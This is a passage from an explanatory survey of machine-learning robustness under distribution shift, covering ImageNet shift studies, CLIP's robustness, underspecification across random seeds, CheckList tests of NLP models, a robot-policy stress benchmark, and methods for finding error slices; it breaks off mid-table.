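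The line can even slope downwards, so that OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, are enough to cause this. To fit a mislabelled example, a model may have to use an irrelevant detail of it, and that detail can mislead the model when conditions change. The OODSelect method searches for subsets of test data on which the line slopes downwards, even when it slopes upwards for the data as a whole.

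A strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also be misleading. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether American workers earn more than $50,000 a year, using records that a language model had first turned into strings of numbers. Many of the models gave the same answer for everybody, so their accuracy was just the share of people for whom that answer was right. Including these useless models made the correlation look stronger than it was. Checking the individual predictions before relying on a high R² would reveal this problem.

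### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy usually rises with familiar accuracy, a method that improves both may have done nothing special about the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. They fit the line to ordinary models and define

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the accuracy the line predicts

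Recht and colleagues' formula can serve as the line for a worked example. The last model in the table is invented.

| Model | Original images | New images | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | +0.4 |
| Invented model | 76.0% | 70.0% | 64.2% | +5.8 |

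The three real models are within half a point of the line, which is less than the uncertainty from testing on 10,000 images. The invented model is far above the line, but PNASNet still gets more of the new images right, so a team that only wants a classifier for such images should choose PNASNet. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps in a way that ordinary progress would not.

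By this standard, most methods meant to improve robustness did very little. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used such methods. Almost all of them stayed close to the line on the rebuilt test set and on photographs of household objects at odd angles. Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. The best model trained this way cut the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another, trained on 300 times the usual number of images, ended slightly below the line.

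Training models to resist deliberate attacks seemed to help on video, where the test was whether a model stayed right across nearly identical frames. These models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset. Yet those built on ResNet-50, a common network, were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the ordinary version. They had lost so much accuracy on normal frames that the line predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method also raise OOD accuracy itself, which they call relative robustness.

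The study also included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to zero on it. Among stronger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. One model's failures were therefore a poor guide to what later models would find hard, which makes it difficult to build a lasting test from them.

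### Artificial corruptions

Collecting new photographs is slow, so many researchers degrade existing ones instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression.

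Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early neural network. Let E(c, s) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The *mean corruption error* is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

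ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. On clean images it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version of the score, which subtracts each model's clean error first. By that measure, robustness had declined slightly since AlexNet.

Higher accuracy on clean images did not always mean better performance on corrupted ones. VGG-19 had a lower error rate than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher mean corruption error (88.9 against 84.7).

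Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the test's corruptions, since the aim is to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on. They cite earlier work in which a network trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

Gains on artificial corruptions mostly did not carry over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A few single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness better than the average of all of them, but training on those corruptions didn't make models much more robust to the new photographs.

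Renditions, such as drawings, paintings and sculptures, were a partial exception. Two methods that distort training images, DeepAugment and AugMix, together gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions. A team might reasonably use artificial fog to test whether its model fails in artificial fog, but a good average score over 15 corruptions is weak evidence about how the model will handle the next real change.

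### Ordinary training against specialised methods

Researchers have also tried to make models robust by training them on several *domains*, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and testing them on a domain they have not seen. Many of the algorithms search for patterns that hold in every training domain, since these may also hold in the new one.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the domains pooled together. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets. Every algorithm had the same budget of 20 randomly chosen settings per test domain, and the whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Ordinary training matched the best of the specialised algorithms.

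It also beat the best published results on four common datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. That comparison is less fair because, on two of the datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work did.

Much of the apparent progress may have come from how researchers chose their settings. A developer normally picks the settings that do best on held-out data, but here there should be no held-out data from the new domain. Some researchers did not report how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every algorithm come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers clearly label any result that used the test domain.

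DomainBed supports careful ordinary training over the alternatives that existed in 2020, but it doesn't show that ordinary training is good enough. On the PACS dataset, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, with 97.8% when the unseen domain was photographs and about 78% when it was cartoons.

### Did CLIP become robust?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that was well above the line. It was trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It can sort images into classes it was never specifically trained on, by checking which class description fits an image best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that it shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. The explanation given in the paper is that a model with no training on ImageNet shouldn't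 be able to exploit patterns that hold only there.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its use of language. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The model that learned from text stayed roughly on the ordinary line, so language alone had not made CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues attribute nearly all of CLIP's robustness to the greater variety of its training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust.

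Varied training data might help simply because it contains images much like those in the tests. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of sketches and paintings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, a public web collection. Only 0.04% had near duplicates in the ImageNet training set.

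The researchers then removed the look-alikes and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and the rest resembled the sketches no more closely than ImageNet did.

| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
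|---|---|---|
| Web images and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| The same without look-alikes | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| What the ImageNet line predicts | 68.3% | about 14% |

Look-alikes accounted for about five points. Some 30 points of effective robustness remained, so copying was clearly not the main explanation.

But the researchers acknowledged a gap in their method. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of other animals and objects, so the retrained model could still learn what sketches look like.

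*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by removing the whole style from the training data. The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to select 57 million natural images. By their count, at least 6.4% of the training set from the 2023 experiment, or about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training had created an illusion of OOD generalisation.

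The later result better answers whether CLIP could understand sketches after seeing only photographs, and it suggests that much of CLIP's apparent ability came from sketches in its training data. The researchers set their classifier so that 98% of the images it labeled natural would be natural. That would leave roughly a million other images in the natural set, so CLIP's true ability may be even lower than this result indicates.

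Renditions in the training data do not explain all of CLIP's advantage, though. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set of ordinary photographs, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lost 12. In the 2023 experiment, removing look-alikes of those photographs from the training data barely changed the result. Broad training data seems to have helped with these photographs in some way that the sketch experiments did not test.

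*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP performed best on natural shifts but did no better than standard ImageNet models on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Part of the dispute is about what "out-of-distribution" means. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on millions of web sketches. For a developer who needs to classify sketches, CLIP's accuracy is useful even if it comes from training on sketches. The distinction matters when a developer expects the same accuracy on images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner.

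### Predicting OOD accuracy without new labels

A team with a trained model often has many images from a new setting but no labels for them. If the team could predict the model's accuracy from the images alone, it could decide where to use the model without paying anyone to label a new test set.

Several methods use a model's confidence to predict its accuracy on new images. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar test images. One method finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, then counts how many of the new images exceed it. If only 70% do, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Other methods use the linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on new ones. Across many models, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows a similar line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

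*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but generally failed on natural shifts. Confidence is a poor guide when a model relies on a spurious correlation, because the model can be confidently wrong. For example, a model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them may be just as confident when it mistakes a land bird in front of a lake for a waterbird.

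A later experiment did not use even the unlabelled images. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, asked whether signals from training can be used to predict that a model is about to become worse on other data. Small networks learned to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of each training image indicated the correct group, and the OOD images lacked it. In many runs, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together before a lasting gap opened.

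A simple statistical model tracked nine quantities over the latest 100 training steps, such as the network's confidence and how fast its parameters were changing, to predict whether the gap would open within the next 200 steps. On a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 74% of the time, and 71–72% in two further batches of runs. In runs where no gap appeared, it raised a false warning about 3% of the time. When Monin applied it to a different type of network, its accuracy fell to 58%, or 65% using only measures of the network's confidence.

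The result is a proof of principle on tiny networks with a perfect shortcut, and Monin doesn't claim that it extends to larger models or other shifts. The warnings also depend indirectly on OOD data, because Monin used the images without the pixel to find when each gap opened, then trained the predictor on those times. A team that wanted such a warning for its own model would first need to measure the failure in a collection of training runs.

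## Stress tests: models with equal scores that fail differently

The ImageNet experiments mostly compared models of different designs, but models of the same design can also differ, because training involves chance. A neural network starts from random internal values and sees its training examples in random order. An arbitrary number called the *random seed* controls both. A new seed gives a different model, usually with almost the same test accuracy, and developers often treat such models as interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a study mostly by Google researchers, found that these models can behave very differently once conditions change.

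### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The equation x + y = 10 has the same problem. Both x = 2, y = 8 and x = 9, y = 1 solve it, and the equation favours neither. Anyone who later needs x − y will get −6 from the first and 8 from the second.

Underspecification is a different problem from a spurious correlation that training data forces on a model. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one skin-cancer classifier came to rely on the ink. The ink did help to predict cancer in that data, so a model needed it to get the best score, and retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, a model can reach the same score with or without the shortcut, so some retrained copies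 will use it and others won't.

The two problems also differ in whether fixing them reduces accuracy. A classifier that ignores the ink loses some accuracy on images like its training data. When the problem is underspecification, a model without the shortcut already exists among the equally accurate ones, and the team only needs a way to identify it.

### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

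D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated epidemic. Each of N people is susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R), and the number of infected people changes by

change in I per day = β × (S/N) × I − I/D

Here D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and β is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible. The simulated data follows this equation exactly, so a forecaster only has to find the right β and D.

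At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

change in I per day ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are enough to estimate this rate but not β and D separately, because any pair of values that gives the same rate fits the data about equally well.

The pairs part ways later, as susceptible people become scarce. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), and at that point

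share of people infected = 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

Three invented pairs show how much this matters. In each, infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days.

| Days infectious (D) | β | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 48% |

In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two fits to the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting program began with a guess for D and adjusted the values until the model matched the case counts, so the forecast depended on that guess. Epidemiologists address this by using studies of how long patients carry the virus to help estimate D, and surveys of how often people meet to help estimate β.

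### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same large neural network with different random seeds to sample its equally good solutions, which are too numerous to list. They confirmed that the copies scored about the same on ordinary test data, then gave them a stress test. If the scores varied much more on the stress test, the behaviour being tested depended on the random seed. Among 50 copies of ResNet-50, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 percentage points on the most heavily pixelated ones from ImageNet-C.

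The study uses three kinds of stress test. The simplest, a *stratified* evaluation, splits the ordinary test set into groups and scores each one. The researchers applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained ten copies, with different random starting values in the final stage of training, and measured each copy's accuracy by skin type. For two skin types, II and IV on a standard scale from light to dark, accuracy varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. Some copies would therefore have looked fairer than others, although the same procedure produced all ten.

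Small groups give noisy scores, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much spread chance alone would produce. For type II (437 images), 29% of shuffles gave a spread at least as wide as the real one, so chance could easily explain it. For type IV (798 images), only 3% did. But with four skin types tested, at least one result that extreme would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the skin results exploratory.

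The evidence from retinal photographs is stronger. It comes from a *shifted* evaluation, which scores a model on data from another source or on deliberately altered data. The model screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. It could help clinics that have few doctors, and these clinics use many makes of camera. The researchers trained ten copies of the model on images from four camera types, varying only the random starting values for *fine-tuning* (further training of an already trained model on data for a particular task), then tested them on 287 images from a fifth type.

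They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. The copies' AUCs differed more on the fifth camera, which was new to them, than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the new camera's smaller sample was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how closely their predicted risks matched how often disease was actually present. It was almost identical on each familiar camera but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that uses the new camera and refers every patient above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it received.

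A *contrastive* evaluation compares a model's answers to inputs that differ in one respect. For one such evaluation, D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

Each model then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". Nothing in the first sentence indicates the doctor's sex, so the two similarity scores should be equal. The researchers calculated the gap between the scores for many professions and checked whether it correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that did not use gender would show a correlation near zero. The 100 models' correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy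 predicted its correlation poorly.

In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics varied from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. BERT's original training also had a clear effect. Models fine-tuned from the same version tended to resemble each other, so a team that downloads a pretrained model also inherits the chance effects of its original training run.

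### Choosing among equally accurate models

A stress-test result therefore describes one trained model. To draw conclusions about a design or a training method, researchers need to test models trained with several random seeds. Few do so with large models, because fine-tuning them is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

Recent results suggest that this is still a problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one fine-tuning recipe gave a small language model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed. Accuracy itself varied between runs by more than any change to the data or recipe had achieved, and the researchers had to abandon five conclusions they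 had already written down. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

If a team trains many copies of a model and keeps the one that does best on a stress test, some of that copy's lead may be luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined models for which a program can prove that no sufficiently small change to an input alters the answer. On one dataset, the correlation between the models' results on two test sets was as low as 0.31, so the best copy on the first set often did not stand out on the second. The team should confirm the chosen copy's score on stress-test data that it did not use to make the choice.

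Another option is to add requirements to the training procedure. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this with a model that predicts whether a prostate-cancer patient will survive for ten years. Trained on 68,345 patients, the model sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour when everything else stayed the same. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve predicted survival. They then retrained the model with that rule built in, and its AUC stayed at 0.77.

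This supports D'Amour and colleagues' view that fixing underspecification need not reduce ordinary accuracy. But Vallon and colleagues tested both models on patients from the same database, so they didn't show that the new model would do better elsewhere.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that was meant to make coming up with stress tests more systematic. Testers draw up a table with a row for each language skill a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three types of test. They then try to fill every cell with tests.

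The examples below come from tests of Google's commercial sentiment model in late 2019. It judged whether a text was positive, negative or neutral.

| Type of test | Example | Correct behaviour | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't matter | Replace one place name with another in a tweet | Same answer | 20.8% |
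| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Not more positive | 34.6% |

The second and third types are contrastive evaluations. They require only a rule for how two of the model's answers should relate, so testers can run them on any unlabelled text.

Simple cases exposed weaknesses that ordinary test data had hidden. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the reviews containing negation, but it failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Another BERT model, which answered questions about short passages, read that John was not a doctor and Mary was. It failed 89.1% of such questions, usually by naming the man as the doctor. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it failed 3.2%.

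Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether the method helped people find more bugs. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its model extensively, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing each had two hours to test an unfamiliar model. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of skills to test found 5.5, and those also given its software for generating test sentences found 6.2. With only six people in each group the figures are rough, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the list, which prompted people to test skills they would otherwise have overlooked.

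### Robots: changes before and during a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) stress-tests robots. It builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "Put the cream cheese on the bowl". Many *policies*, the models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, now complete more than 90% of the standard tasks. But the researchers noticed that policies still made the usual grasping motion when the target object was gone, and moved in almost the same way when meaningless text replaced the instruction.

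The new benchmark has 22 kinds of change made before a task begins, such as a shifted camera, and 20 made during it, such as a target that moves as the arm approaches. Reviewers watched simulated runs in six rounds to check that the altered tasks were still possible. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% on the unaltered tasks, from 33.9% to 71.2% with changes made beforehand, and from 35.3% to 81.8% with changes made during the task. Changes during a task lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average.

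Five of the policies were within 1.4 points of each other on the unaltered tasks but had very different weaknesses:

| Policy | Unaltered tasks | All changes before the task | Camera and image changes before the task | Altered control timing before the task | All changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 35.7% | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 70.1% |
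| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |

A factory where vibration gradually shifts the cameras might choose Cosmos Policy, while one with a slow control network would do much better with LingBot-VA. Neither factory could tell this from the scores under unaltered conditions. However, the researchers tested only one released version of each policy, so by D'Amour and colleagues' reasoning, FastWAM's trouble with cameras could come from its design or from chance in one training run.

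Testing a policy on a change made before a task doesn't show how it will handle a similar change made during the task. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place to put the object had moved before the task, but only 29.2% when it moved during the task. It handled camera changes better during the task (60.8%) than before it (6.3%).

The benchmark also measures recovery. In one test, the simulator holds the gripper open the first time the robot tries to grasp an object. In another, it takes the object from the robot partway to the destination and puts it down within reach. The five policies with detailed results recovered from the failed grasp 86–95% of the time but from losing the object only 18–65%. The first test may be easier because the object stays where the robot last saw it.

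The researchers also tested interventions after each of the 20 changes that occur during a task, comparing them with letting the policy continue. Pausing the robot raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Returning the arm to its earlier position made little difference to the four policies that benefited from pausing. Replaying movements recorded in an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five by 17 to 41 points.

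These results suggest that pausing, a simple fallback, can help a good deal. After a pause, the policy π0.5 succeeded 89–98% of the time whatever the change had been, about as often as on unaltered tasks. But many of the disturbances may simply have ended during the pause, and pausing would help less with a change that lasts.

Combined changes produced the worst results. Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time with a tighter, repositioned opening and 81.7% of the time when the arm and gripper were out of sync. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 71% of the time with both. It succeeded only 11.7% of the time, and the other four policies in this experiment scored between 11% and 13%. The benchmark has eight tasks and these rates are all close to one in eight, so perhaps every policy succeeded at one task and failed at the other seven. The cause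 could be a real weakness that the policies share, or a fault in how the simulator combines the two changes.

Once a stress test has exposed a weakness, developers can train the model to reduce it. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,600 demonstrations, half of which included five kinds of change. On other tasks with the same kinds of change, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With shifted cameras, the success rate reached only 20.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy would perform better under kinds of change that weren't in its fine-tuning data.

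### Weaknesses that nobody suspected

A stress test can only reveal a weakness that somebody thought to test for, and passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass others. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 BERT models on whether one sentence follows from another, using stress tests that covered problems such as spelling errors, negation and numbers. A model's result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another.

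Many researchers therefore also test models on a general OOD dataset, built by other people from other material, hoping it will reveal problems they didn't anticipate. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works for known weaknesses. They took ten models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage, all trained on a dataset called SQuAD. Earlier research had documented five shortcuts in such models, including choosing words that appear near the question's own words in the passage and answering a "Who" question with the first person named.

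The researchers split SQuAD's test questions into those a shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't, and measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the ten models by average reliance and compared this ranking with the one from each test dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

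| Test dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Three of the out-of-distribution datasets did slightly better than the ordinary test set, and two did much worse. A team that used NaturalQuestions to choose its model would have picked one that lost 4.65% of its accuracy, on average, when a shortcut stopped working, compared with 3.61% for the model that relied least on shortcuts.

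Testing on an OOD dataset can fail to reveal a shortcut that also works on that dataset. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on SearchQA and TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as heavily as one trained on SQuAD. On such data, a model may even score higher by using a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula and colleagues (2024) had already found that methods for removing biases raised OOD scores without a matching fall in reliance on the biased features. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA was the second-worst dataset for training but the best for testing. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also distorted the results.

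A dataset labeled "out-of-distribution" may not expose a particular weakness. A team can check by testing a few models known to have the weakness to different degrees and seeing whether their scores on the dataset put them in the right order. Adding more datasets does not replace this check, because the average over all five OOD datasets (0.76) did no better than AdversarialQA alone and worse than TriviaQA. If the team already knows of a shortcut, splitting its own test set takes less work and is more direct.

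Like the stress tests, the comparison covers only known weaknesses, because it judges each dataset by five known shortcuts. NaturalQuestions might be sensitive to another weakness that nobody has yet described. To find such weaknesses, developers need tools that can search for failures without a predefined list.

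## How vision teams search for unknown failures

Developers of computer-vision models can look for unsuspected weaknesses by reviewing a model's mistakes themselves or by using a program to group the mistakes.

### How developers looked for failures in 2023

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 data scientists and engineers from 17 companies and public organisations. Seven had long experience with vision models, and four had built only a few. Each spent about an hour thinking aloud about whether an invented company's model was ready to use. The company wanted the model to help blind people understand the rooms around them by telling kitchens, dining rooms, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms apart. An intern who had since left had trained it on photographs from a web search.

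The researchers had planted faults in the case. The web photographs were high-resolution images of stylish rooms, while users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. In the training images, every living room had a television and no other room did, so the model could have learned to recognise televisions rather than living rooms.

Participants typically began with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another. They picked a common mix-up, such as between kitchens and dining rooms, looked at the images and guessed a cause. Some also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. The most experienced participants looked closely at the images only after trying other model designs and settings. Most participants then changed something and retrained the model to see whether it improved. Only three tested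 their guess before making a change, for instance by masking parts of an image to see how the answer changed.

Few participants looked for failures that the test score couldn't reveal. Only two, both experienced, worried that users' photographs would differ from the training images. Among participants with moderate or long experience, 75% did not discuss searching for hidden failures until the interviewer prompted them.

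The participants also relied heavily on intuition to decide when the model was good enough. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people's safety was at stake, another wanted as much accuracy as possible, and others would have left the decision to the client. Nobody had a precise way to judge how severe each failure was. One participant worried that "the success of debugging is left to the sensitivity of the expert".

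Apart from saliency maps and a few common programming tools, the participants used almost none of the methods researchers had developed for finding failures, mainly because they didn't know about them. None had taken a course that taught a procedure for handling failures. Several wanted software that would summarise what a set of misclassified images had in common, or let them ask in words what the model had learned.

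The 2023 exercise used an invented case with no deadlines or customers, and the interviews took place before capable vision-language models, which take both images and text, were widely available. Newer studies of practice are narrower. In the survey for *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), many practitioners said that machine-learning developers often put experiments ahead of rigorous testing. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) draws on four early interviews, all with academic researchers. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) covers ten people on two car-vision teams, but its subject is data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training and inflates the score. None of these studies repeats the 2023 exercise, so it is hard to tell how much habits have changed.

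### Finding failing groups automatically

Researchers call a group of inputs on which a model does unusually badly an *error slice*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it by a margin, ε:

average loss in the group > average loss on all data + ε

The members should also share something a person can recognise. This second condition makes a group useful, since any set of mistakes meets the first.

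Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe a tool called Barlow that searches for such groups without anyone labelling the images' contents. It uses a second model, which its developers trained to withstand small deliberate changes to images. The internal features of such robust models tend to match things people can see, such as a handle or a patch of grass. The search has five steps:

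1. Run every image through the robust model and record its features, which are numbers that measure how strongly the image shows each visual pattern.
2. Take all the images of one class and mark whether the model under test got each one right.
3. Keep the 20 features that reveal most about whether the model was wrong.
4. Fit a small decision tree, which splits the images by whether a feature is above or below some value. Look for a branch with a high error rate that also contains a large share of all the errors.
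5. Show people the images in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of where it appears, and copies altered to exaggerate it. They then put the failure into words.

On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 got 13.4% of the trench-coat images wrong. On the images where the feature for light-coloured coats was weak, it got 32.0% wrong. These images contained 82% of all the errors, so they made up about a third of the class, and the error rate on the rest was about 3.6%. The failure could be named "trench coats that aren't light-coloured".

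A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Singla and colleagues searched the training images, because ImageNet has far more of them per class than test images. Mistakes on training images are weaker evidence of how a model will do on new ones. The method also finds only correlations. For example, dark coats might appear more often in crowded street scenes, and the crowds could be causing the errors.

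In a test of the pictures used in step 5, 312 online workers described 1,200 features. For more than 800 of these, their average ratings for ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow for an hour each. All of them could describe the features in at least one of the two sets of failures they saw, and ten could for both. One noticed that the model seemed to be using hair to recognise seat belts. When asked what they would do about the failures, the practitioners most often chose to collect more data.

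### Do the descriptions hold up?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that the Microsoft study never checked whether the participants' descriptions were correct, and ran a study that did. Fifteen computer-science students looked at groups of images from two search tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and at random groups of a model's mistakes. For each group, they described where they thought the model did badly.

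The researchers then drew a new sample of up to 40 images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| What the students saw | Share of descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
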